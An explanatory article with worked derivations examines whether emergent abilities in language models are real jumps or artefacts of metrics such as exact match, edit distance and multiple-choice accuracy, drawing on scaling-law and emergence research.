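# How the choice of metric makes neural network progress look smooth or abrupt

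## What is measured, and what counts as a jump

Language models are neural networks that predict text, and developers compare them by their scores on tests of skills such as arithmetic, general knowledge and translation. As models get larger, many of these scores improve gradually, but some stay at their lowest level through several increases in size and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of the steep rise comes from a change in the networks and how much comes from the formula that converts their output into a score.

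Google trained its LaMDA models in sizes from 2 million to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) examines their performance on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Under exact match, which scores an answer 1 if all of it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, models of up to about 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, and the score rose sharply only at 68 billion. But the probability that the models gave to the correct answer rose with size even while exact match stayed near zero. The larger failing models were closer to being right than the smaller ones, though exact match scored them all about the same.

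Wei and colleagues checked six tasks in this way. On all six, the probabilities improved even while the small models' test scores stayed flat, so those models were getting better. The smooth score does not remove the jump completely, though. On the arithmetic task and two others like it, the probability curve also has an "elbow" at the model size where the test score starts to rise sharply.

### Log-likelihood and loss

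Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, called the log-likelihood of the answer. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, so lower is better.

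Suppose the correct answer has two tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The full answer then has probability 0.10, its log-likelihood is ln 0.10 = −2.30, and the loss is 1.15 per token. A larger model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, which raises the answer's probability to 0.18 and its log-likelihood to −1.71, and lowers the loss to 0.86 per token. If each model samples its answer from its own probabilities, both are still wrong more than 80% of the time.

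Log-likelihood is measured on text that a researcher gives the model, while exact match is measured on text that the model produces, and the two can differ for reasons unrelated to the scoring formula. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of finding out which of several answers a model favours. One ranks declarative statements by the likelihood the model gives them, and the other asks the model. Accuracy by ranking improves slowly with model size, while accuracy by asking often starts lower in small models, then rises fast and ends well ahead. So a smooth likelihood curve beside a steep accuracy curve may partly reflect two different skills.

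### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of training data and of training compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the relation as

$$L(X) = L_\infty + A\,X^{-\alpha}$$

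where X is the resource, L∞ is a floor that no amount of the resource gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in X multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−α). Halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. With α = 0.3 that is about ten times as much, and with α = 0.05 it is about a million times.

Exponents are small in many language-model experiments, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and slopes differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local description of a given family of models. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law. These laws mostly concern average loss over large bodies of text. Whether the loss on the correct answers to one particular task follows a similar curve has to be tested separately, and much of the dispute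 about jumps depends on the answer.

This worked example uses an invented family of models whose loss on some one-token answers halves with every tenfold increase in size (α ≈ 0.30, floor zero). The probability of the right token is e^(−loss). *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same conversion in its model of the problem. The last column is a thresholded metric, which gives full credit when the loss is below 0.3 and no credit otherwise.

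| Parameters | Loss | Probability of the right token | Thresholded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1 |

### Continuous, linear, steep, predictable

People who call a score "smooth" may mean any of four things, and arguments about jumps often slide between them.

A metric is continuous if a small change in the model's probabilities makes only a small change in the score. Log-likelihood is continuous, and so is the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities given to the options and the true outcome. The thresholded score in the table is not continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the loss crosses 0.3.

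A metric is linear if each equal rise in the error rate changes the score by the same amount. Token edit distance, the number of single-token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer, is roughly linear in the share of tokens the model gets wrong. The Brier score is continuous but not linear, because it squares the errors. A linear metric can also be discontinuous. Suppose the model always outputs its most probable token, and only one other token is about as likely as the correct one. When the correct token's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the output changes from wrong to right and the edit distance drops by one.

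Steepness is a property of the curve that results when someone plots the score against scale, and it needs no discontinuity. Take a score that depends on the number of parameters N as

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{1 + (10^{10}/N)^4}$$

At 3 billion parameters this score is 0.8%, and at 30 billion it is 98.8%. The curve between them is continuous, and even at its steepest point, a model with 1% more parameters scores only about one percentage point higher. A laboratory that trained only the 3-billion and 30-billion models would see what looks like a sudden jump. A third model at 10 billion parameters would score 50%, and a few more in between would show the gradual rise. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei grants that, in theory, a model with 1,000,000 parameters is unlikely to perform at chance while one with 1,000,001 reaches 90%. He replies that the flat part of the curve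 still gives no warning of the rise, which is a separate question from whether the curve is continuous.

Predictability depends on the forecaster as well as the curve. A score is predictable if someone with only the small models' results can estimate the large model's score within a useful margin. The thresholded score in the table is discontinuous and as steep as a score can be, but anyone who knows the rule and has the losses in the first three rows can predict it. If the halving trend continues, the loss will cross 0.3 at about 26 billion parameters. A forecaster with only the three zeros could not predict where the score would change.

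Progress can also be smooth but hard to forecast. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the last, have losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.63, with a measurement error of about 0.01. At least two smooth curves fit these losses. One has no floor and falls by 10% at each step. The other has a floor at 1.0, and the part above the floor falls by 20% at each step. Three steps further on, the first has reached 1.18 and the second 1.33, and a forecaster cannot tell from the three small models which is right. Zhao and Ren point out more generally that uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of a forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the measured range, and that having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty.

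Continuous scores can also change abruptly. Wei points to a task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where LaMDA's loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which performance begins to improve only once the model's loss on its training text falls below a threshold, under both continuous and discontinuous metrics. A continuous metric removes the jumps that the scoring rule creates, but the underlying performance may still change abruptly.

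### Scale, training time and the logarithmic axis

Researchers report jumps along two different horizontal axes. One is scale, where each point is a separate trained model and the models may differ in more than size. For example, the first LaMDA model that succeeded at arithmetic had about 2.4 times as many parameters as the last one that failed, but it was also trained on more than twice as much text, so its training used about five times as much compute. The jump looks sudden partly because the gap between the two models is so wide.

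When progress is plotted against training time, each point is a snapshot of the same model at a different stage. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 1.9 billion parameters whose scores on C-Eval and MMLU, two multiple-choice benchmarks on which guessing gives 25%, stayed around 27 and 26 for the first trillion tokens of training. Over the next 200 billion tokens they rose to roughly 36 and 33, although the mixture of training data did not change. The developers could not explain the rise. Grokking, in which a network starts to answer unseen examples correctly long after it has mastered its training examples, is also a jump in training time. A jump on one axis does not imply a jump on the other. For example, every model in a family might learn a skill abruptly, each at a different point in training, while the finished models improve gradually with size.

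Some researchers use the loss itself as the horizontal axis. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots task accuracy against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on held-out text, for training snapshots of models of several sizes. The curves for different sizes roughly line up. On six tasks chosen for their abrupt scaling, accuracy still climbs sharply once perplexity drops below 8 (a loss of about 2.1).

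Plots against scale nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. Critics have argued that this produces the jumps, and a logarithmic axis can indeed make steady growth look abrupt. For example, a score that rises by one point per billion parameters is a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100 billion, but the score gains 9 points over the first and 90 over the second, so the curve looks flat and then shoots up.

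Wei answered by redrawing GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear axis. The spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural default because developers scale up their models by multiplication, as with Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He seems to be right about the arithmetic example. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters does not quite double the size, so a score proportional to size would not quite double either. The choice of axis therefore cannot explain a rise from near zero to far above it. The criticism still applies to gentler curves, so it helps to check the plot on the other axis before calling a bend a jump.

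### The first reports

The discussion began with GPT-3, which OpenAI's researchers introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested models of several sizes on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each, and counted only exactly correct answers. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and scored less than 10% on everything else. The largest, with 175 billion, reached 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. It scored about 25% on four-digit problems and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. The researchers called this a significant jump. On most of their word-unscrambling tests, performance improved smoothly with model size.

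In the 2022 BIG-bench collaboration, 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks for language models, according to Quanta Magazine. Scores on most tasks improved steadily with model size. On others, scores stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. They defined numerical indicators, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", to sort the tasks.

They also noticed that the log-likelihood of the correct answers improved smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* credits them, in its related-work discussion, with the hypothesis that the metric was partly responsible. Researchers therefore suspected the metrics as early as the first systematic survey of jumps, before the best-known paper on either side appeared.

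### Emergent abilities and phase transitions

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues supplied the term that stuck. They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues split this into two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, and most later argument uses their labels. Sharpness is steepness as defined above, and does not require a discontinuity.

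In their 2022 definition, Wei and colleagues write that these abilities are absent in small models and "thus" cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating small models' performance. That follows if the forecaster extrapolates the test score itself, since a row of zeros extrapolates to zero. But a forecaster can instead extrapolate the loss and convert the result to a score, as the thresholded score in the table shows, so "unpredictable" in the definition means only unpredictable by the first method. Wei later described it as an open question whether a smoother measure could predict scores such as exact match.

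Researchers have mistaken a flat performance curve for a limit of their approach. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the full-size GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, which has a broadly similar architecture, later rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

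Deciding whether an ability is "present" also takes some judgment. Two of the paper's co-authors sorted BIG-bench tasks by hand into emergent and not emergent, and they acknowledged that "near-random" is a subjective standard. The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed either. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the definition but notes that others contest the suddenness.

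Wei and colleagues also describe the change as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change in a system's collective state at a critical value, such as water freezing at 0 °C. In physics, the change is exactly abrupt only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A system's average properties derive from a sum with one smooth term for each state it can be in, and a sum of finitely many smooth terms is smooth. For example, in a toy magnet of n atoms that must all point the same way, up or down, the average magnetisation is tanh(nx), where x is the strength of an outside field in suitable units. With 10 atoms, the magnetisation rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as x moves from −0.1 to 0.1. With 1,000 atoms, the same rise happens between −0.001 and 0.001, and the curve becomes a true step only as n goes to infinity. A glass of water holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so the difference from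 a truly abrupt change is too small to notice.

The analogy with language models is loose in two respects. First, a physicist holds the size of the system fixed, or takes it to infinity, and varies something else, such as temperature. On a scaling curve, size is the variable, so there is no infinite limit in which the step could become exact. Second, freezing is sharp but predictable once someone has measured it, whereas Wei and colleagues use the term only for changes that are also unpredictable. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that an S-shaped performance curve does not by itself imply a transition of the kind physicists study, and looks for one in continuous measurements of the network's internal workings. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither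 necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense, which the physicist Philip Anderson set out in 1972. They hold that emergence in this sense depends on whether the network has come to work in a way that a new and simpler description captures.

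## Exact match: when every part of an answer must be right

Exact match can produce an abrupt benchmark curve through arithmetic alone. It gives no credit unless every token is right, so a model's expected score is the product of its chances of getting each token right. When an answer has many tokens, that product stays near zero until each chance is close to 1.

Suppose the reference answer has L tokens (L stands for length in this derivation, not loss), and a model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p³, and the whole answer with probability

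$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

| p | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.077 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

A model that improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 makes 60% fewer token errors. It now gets a 50-token answer right about once in 70,000 attempts, so its score on a test of ordinary size would almost certainly be zero both before and after the improvement. Improving from p = 0.95 to p = 0.99 raises per-token accuracy by only four percentage points, but it raises the exact-match score on 50-token answers from 8% to 61%.

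Zhao and Ren derive the same formula for a chain of steps and give its slope, L p^(L−1) in the notation used here. For ten-token answers, one more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds 0.02 percentage points to the score at p = 0.5 and nearly ten close to p = 1. With longer answers, the rise happens closer to p = 1. A model reaches 50% exact match at p = 0.87 on five-token answers, 0.93 on ten and 0.986 on fifty.

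The curve is steep but has no break, unlike the curve for the thresholded score in the previous section. Any single answer scores 0 or 1, but the expected score, p^L, changes smoothly with p.

### Adding a scaling law

Charts of emergent abilities have model size on the horizontal axis, or training compute, and not p. To get a curve against size, Schaeffer and colleagues combine the product with a scaling law. Let the loss per token fall with the number of parameters N as cN^(−a), where c and a are positive constants and a plays the part of α in the scaling law of the previous section. The probability of the right token is e^(−loss), so

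$$p(N) = e^{-cN^{-a}}, \qquad \text{exact match}(N) = p(N)^L = e^{-LcN^{-a}}$$

In the previous section's invented family of models, loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, so a ≈ 0.30. This table extends the example to larger models and longer answers.

| Parameters | Loss per token | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.1% | 0.17% | 0.0003% |
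| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Each column repeats the column to its left, one row lower. Doubling the length of the answer doubles its total loss, and a model ten times larger halves it again, so the two changes cancel. The general rule comes from rewriting the exponent:

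$$LcN^{-a} = c\left(\frac{N}{L^{1/a}}\right)^{-a}$$

On a logarithmic axis of model size, the curve for an L-token answer therefore has the same shape as the curve for a one-token answer, but is shifted to the right by a factor of L^(1/a). With a = 0.30, a model must be about 2,000 times larger to score as well on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer.

Increasing the answer length L makes the exact-match curve steeper when plotted against p, but not when plotted against the logarithm of model size N. A high score on long answers requires p to be very close to 1, where p rises slowly as the model grows. This slow rise cancels the extra steepness of p^L.

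The long-answer curves in the table look more like emergence because they stay flat until larger model sizes. If a laboratory trains models from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, its scores might rise from 20% to 67% on one-token answers but only from 0% to 4% on eight-token answers. Models with 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters would score 20% and 45% on the eight-token answers. The one-token curve also has a flat stretch, but at sizes smaller than any the laboratory trained.

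### How steep the curve can be

The formula also puts a limit on how fast exact match can rise. Write u for the total loss on the answer, LcN^(−a), so that the score is e^(−u). When ln N increases by a small amount, u falls at the rate au, and the score rises at the rate

$$\frac{d\,(\text{exact match})}{d \ln N} = a\,u\,e^{-u} \le \frac{a}{e}$$

The maximum comes at u = 1, where the score is 37%. A tenfold increase in size is 2.30 units of ln N, so it can add at most about 0.85a to the score. This limit does not depend on L or c. With a = 0.30, the limit is about 25 points, which is also the largest gain from one row to the next in every column of the table.

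Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss on general text falls as a power of parameter count, with an exponent of 0.076. If the loss on a task's answers fell at that rate, exact match could rise by at most about 6.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and going from 10% to 90% would take more than seventeen such increases. For exact match to rise that much within a single tenfold increase, the exponent would have to be at least 1.34.

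GPT-3's score on three-digit subtraction rose much faster than this, from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 94.2% at 175 billion. Under the formula, the total loss on the answer would have to fall at least 38-fold while the model grew 13-fold. That requires an exponent of at least 1.4, about eighteen times the exponent for general text. So exact match cannot turn the slow decline of general text loss into a rise this steep. Either the loss on subtraction answers fell much faster than the loss on general text, or one of the formula's assumptions fails for these models.

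Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration and say that their explanation does not depend on it. They give no values for c or the exponent a. Their plot of the loss covers 1 to 100 billion parameters, with marks on the loss axis at 1 and 0.1. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.1 over that range, then a = 0.5, and exact match on five-token answers rises from 0.7% to 21% to 61% in two tenfold steps. With the same starting loss and a = 0.076, the exponent for general text, it would rise from 0.7% to only 3% over the whole range. The sharp rise in the illustration therefore requires both a demanding metric and a loss that falls several times faster than the loss on general text.

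The derivation assumes that the loss can fall to zero. If the loss per token cannot fall below 0.05, exact match can never exceed 61% on ten-token answers or 8% on fifty-token answers, and the maximum slope shrinks by the same factor. Because these limits are lower for longer answers, the curves are no longer shifted copies of one another. A loss of zero is plausible for a sum, which has one right answer, but not for a translation, which can be worded correctly in many ways.

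It also assumes that every token has the same exponent. If the exponents differ, the limit on the slope still holds when a is replaced by the largest of them. A test that mixes easy and hard questions averages several curves, and an average cannot be steeper than the steepest curve in it. Dropping either assumption can therefore make the rise gentler, but it cannot make a slowly falling loss produce a steep rise. Researchers can check the curve's shape by taking logarithms of the score twice, which turns the curve into a straight line against ln N.

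Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove a version of the result for answers with k separate fields, each right with probability s. Exact match stays below any chosen level η until s reaches η^(1/k). To reach 10% exact match, s must be 0.63 with five fields and 0.955 with fifty. They assume that the error rate 1 − s shrinks as a power of scale with exponent α, and conclude that a k-field item passes a given threshold at a scale k^(1/α) times larger than a single field does.

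Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because it shows that this scale is sufficient but not that it is necessary. At a threshold of 50%, the error rate for ten fields has to be about 7.5 times lower than for one field, but their formula gives ten times. The two figures are closer at high thresholds, where 1 − s and −ln s are nearly equal.

Alpay and Alakkad also tested current language models of weak to moderate strength on a multi-field task. Exact match stayed near zero until a single system rose above that level, while a graded score rose smoothly. This fits the theory, although one such system is little evidence about the shape of a curve.

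### When tokens do not fail independently

Schaeffer and colleagues state that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. How much the false assumption matters depends on how one obtains p.

Suppose a model gets a share p of the tokens right in its own answers, which are each L tokens long. If errors always come together, so that an answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong, exact match equals p. With p = 0.9 and L = 10, that is 90%, compared with 35% in the table. If no answer has more than one wrong token, exact match is 1 − L(1 − p), which is zero for the same p and L. A per-token accuracy of 90% on ten-token answers is therefore compatible with any exact match score from 0 to 90%. There is good reason to expect errors to cluster in arithmetic, since a model that misreads one of the numbers is likely to get several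 digits wrong.

Zhao and Ren avoid the problem by defining the per-step probability as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the probability of complete success whether or not the steps are independent, and the formula only needs the chances to be equal. When errors always come together, the first token is right with probability p and, if it is, every later one is right with probability 1, so the product is p, as it should be.

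The loss on a reference answer is computed from these conditional probabilities. If a question has only one acceptable answer and a model samples from its own probabilities, the model's chance of an exact match equals e^(−total loss) exactly, provided the total includes the token that ends the answer. That token matters because a model that writes 380 when the answer is 38 gets both digits right but still fails.

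Per-token accuracy averaged across questions can give a misleading estimate of exact-match accuracy. Suppose every answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half of the questions and half of the tokens right on the rest. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.75, which gives an estimate of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, but its exact-match score would be about 50%. Zhao and Ren give a similar warning about repeated attempts. If a model always fails half the questions and always solves the other half, it solves half of them in two attempts each, while a calculation from its average success rate of one half would give three quarters.

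The formula predicts too high an exact-match score when some parts of an answer are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets two digits of a four-digit answer right and guesses the other two, with a one-in-ten chance on each. It gets 55% of the digits right on average, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 0.55⁴, or about 9%, but the actual score is 1%. Differences in difficulty between questions have the opposite effect, making the prediction too low. A real test has both kinds of variation, and the two errors may not cancel.

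The formula also assumes that the model samples its answers. Many evaluations instead take the most probable token at each position. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 at each of five positions, it produces the right answer 8% of the time by sampling and every time by taking the most probable token. With the most probable token, each question changes from wrong to right at some model size. If many questions change at similar sizes, the average score can rise faster than the a/e limit allows. This is one way GPT-3's subtraction score could have risen so steeply without an exponent of 1.4.

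The formula doesn't hold when a model can correct its own mistakes in a task with many steps where only the final result counts. If the model notices and repairs a share r of its faulty steps, its chance of getting past each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.9 and 50 steps, it succeeds 0.5% of the time without repairs, 8% if it repairs half of its errors, and 61% if it repairs nine in ten. A small improvement in noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than a small improvement in avoiding them, but anyone applying the formula would attribute all of the gain to p.

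Exact match can also mark correct answers wrong when a question has several acceptable answers. Suppose the right answer is 4.5, and a model writes "4.5" 50% of the time and "4.50" 45% of the time. If only "4.5" is accepted, the model scores 50%, although 95% of its answers are correct. Its true chance of being right is the sum of the probabilities of all the acceptable strings. A change in score may therefore reflect only a change in how the model writes its answers.

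### Partial credit by token edit distance

Token edit distance gives a model credit for the parts of an answer that it gets right. If the model's answer has the right length and its only errors are wrong tokens in some positions, the expected distance is approximately

$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1 - p)$$

On ten-token answers, the distance falls from 5 to 2 to 1 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, while exact match rises from 0.1% to 11% to 35%. Each extra percentage point of per-token accuracy reduces the distance by a tenth of an error, wherever the model starts. The distance formula holds even if errors are not independent, because clustering does not change their average number. In GPT-3's arithmetic answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found roughly the predicted dependence on length for both metrics.

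Allowing additions and deletions can bring the edit distance below L(1 − p), which they treat as a lower bound because they assume missing or extra tokens can only add to the distance. If the reference answer is 12345 and the model writes 23451, every digit is in the wrong place, but deleting the last 1 and adding a 1 at the front corrects the answer. A single slip can therefore count as five errors in a position-by-position comparison but only two under edit distance.

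Edit distance divided by answer length is 1 − p(N), the share of tokens that are wrong. This is one minus the value in the table's one-token column, and its greatest slope against ln N is also a/e. Under the scaling law, edit distance per token therefore changes just as steeply as exact match, but at model sizes smaller by a factor of L^(1/a). Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, the share of correct tokens rises from 20% to 67%, while exact match on eight-token answers reaches only 4%. A forecaster who has only those models can see a trend in the share of correct tokens but hardly any in exact match.

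A model's edit distance can fall without the model becoming more useful. Wei argues that the answer to 15 + 23 has to be 38. He accepts that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but says that giving it partial credit does not help to test addition and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

Edit distance supports the charge that partial credit is arbitrary. If each digit is a token, 37 and 98 are both one change away from the correct answer, 38, so they get the same credit. Numerical distance would rank 37 far ahead, because it is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60. To someone who needs the correct sum, 37 is no more useful than 98. The two metrics can even rank answers in opposite orders. If the correct answer is 99, then 19 ranks higher by edit distance because it needs one change and 100 needs three, but 100 is much closer numerically.

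The credit also depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. If 38 is a single token, 37 and 98 each have their only token wrong, so edit distance gives neither any partial credit. Two models that write the same wrong digits can therefore get different distances, unless the evaluator divides both answers into tokens the same way before counting.

Wei's objection is strongest when the test is meant to show whether a model can add. For forecasting, an intermediate score only needs to track something that later determines exact match, and the number of wrong digits may do so even if nobody wants an answer with one wrong digit. But in the four-digit example, a model could perfect the two easy digits while still guessing the hard ones. Its edit distance would improve steadily, while its exact-match score could not rise above 1%. Reporting accuracy for each digit position would reveal this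 problem, which an average distance hides.

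## Multiple choice: when the correct option must beat its rivals

Exact match depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on which wrong answers the test writers chose. A model can give the correct option a probability below 1% and still get full credit if every other option gets less. A larger model can also give the correct option more probability than a smaller model did and lose the point, because a wrong option gained even more.

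### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes a procedure in which software pairs the question with each option, computes the log-likelihood of the option's text, and counts the option with the highest value as the model's answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) instead lists the options under the letters A to D and compares only the probabilities of those four letters as the next token. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which the developers of closed models may not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for open models but has closed models write their answers.

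Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow the calculation step by step. Their team includes all three authors of the 2023 *Mirage* paper, and the study appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to the text of option i, out of everything it could have written. This is e raised to the power of the option's log-likelihood. The next step ignores all text except the offered options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

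$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct option has the largest q, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same rescaled probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = (1 - q_{\text{correct}})^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong } i} q_i^2$$

Suppose two models from an invented family answer the same four-option question.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option, out of all text | 0.004 | 0.008 |
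| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −5.52 | −4.83 |
| Probabilities of the rivals, out of all text | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.009, 0.002, 0.001 |
| Correct option after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rivals after rescaling | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.575 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model doubles the correct option's probability, which improves that option's log-likelihood. But the total probability of the four options also doubles, so the correct option's share stays at 0.40. With that share, it wins if its three rivals have 0.20 each but loses if one of them has 0.45.

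The Brier score is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.6² + 0.45² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.575 for the larger one. Uniform guessing, which gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25, scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Lower is better, so both models beat uniform guessing on this question, even though the larger one picks the wrong option.

Rescaling divides every option's probability by the same total, so it cannot change which option ranks first. It does change how much the correct option's probability depends on the others. On a four-option question, the model is certain to answer correctly if the correct option's share is above 0.5 and certain to answer wrongly if it is below 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the rivals. The Brier score also depends on this division. With 0.40 on the correct option, it ranges from 0.48,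 when the rivals are equal, to 0.72, when one rival has all of the remaining 0.60.

The Brier score and accuracy can rank two answers differently. A model that puts probability 0.30 on the correct option and splits the rest equally among its rivals answers correctly, with a Brier score of 0.65. A model that puts 0.45 on the correct option, 0.50 on one rival and 0.05 on another answers incorrectly, but its Brier score is better, at 0.555.

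A very small change in probability can change which option the model picks. If the correct option has probability 0.42 and its rivals have 0.43, 0.10 and 0.05, the model scores 0 on accuracy. If 0.02 then moves from the strongest rival to the correct option, the correct option leads by 0.44 to 0.41 and the model scores 1. The Brier score falls only from 0.534 to 0.494.

The scoring rule also affects which option wins. Longer options usually have lower probabilities, so some benchmarks divide each option's log-likelihood by its length in characters before comparing them. Suppose a model is asked what bronze is made of and gives "copper" a log-likelihood of −4.2 and "an alloy of copper and tin" −13.0. Without the division, "copper" wins. With it, the values are −0.70 and −0.50, so the alloy wins even though the model's probabilities are the same.

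### From one question to a whole test

On a test of 1,000 questions, flipping one answer between wrong and right changes accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a large jump requires many answers to flip at about the same model size.

Suppose each question has a crossing point, the model size at which the correct option overtakes its strongest rival and stays ahead. Accuracy at any size is then the share of questions whose crossing point the model has passed. If the crossing points follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic axis of model size, accuracy is

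$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_{10} N - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the average crossing point and σ is the spread, measured in tenfold increases in size. This table puts the average at 10 billion parameters and compares a narrow spread with a wide one.

| Parameters | Narrow spread (σ = 0.2) | Wide spread (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 2% |
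| 1 billion | 0% | 16% |
| 3.2 billion | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 99.4% | 69% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 84% |
| 1 trillion | 100% | 98% |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the model grows by a factor of about 3.3 with the narrow spread and about 370 with the wide spread. Both tests score each question as all or nothing, so the steepness of the curve depends on the choice of questions and on how the models learn to answer them, not on the scoring rule.

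Accuracy curves on real multiple-choice tests start at the level of guessing, not at zero. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) remove this floor by rescaling accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. On a test with a 25% floor, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5. They estimate each benchmark's floor from ten very small models trained for the purpose, instead of assuming it is one divided by the number of options.

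The correct option can also gain and lose the lead more than once as models grow. Suppose one wrong option states a popular misconception. A small model might spread its probability almost evenly and rank the correct option first by luck. A medium-sized model that has picked up the misconception gets the question wrong, and a large one that has learned the facts gets it right again. Accuracy at a given size is the share of questions on which the correct option leads, so it rises only when more questions go from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

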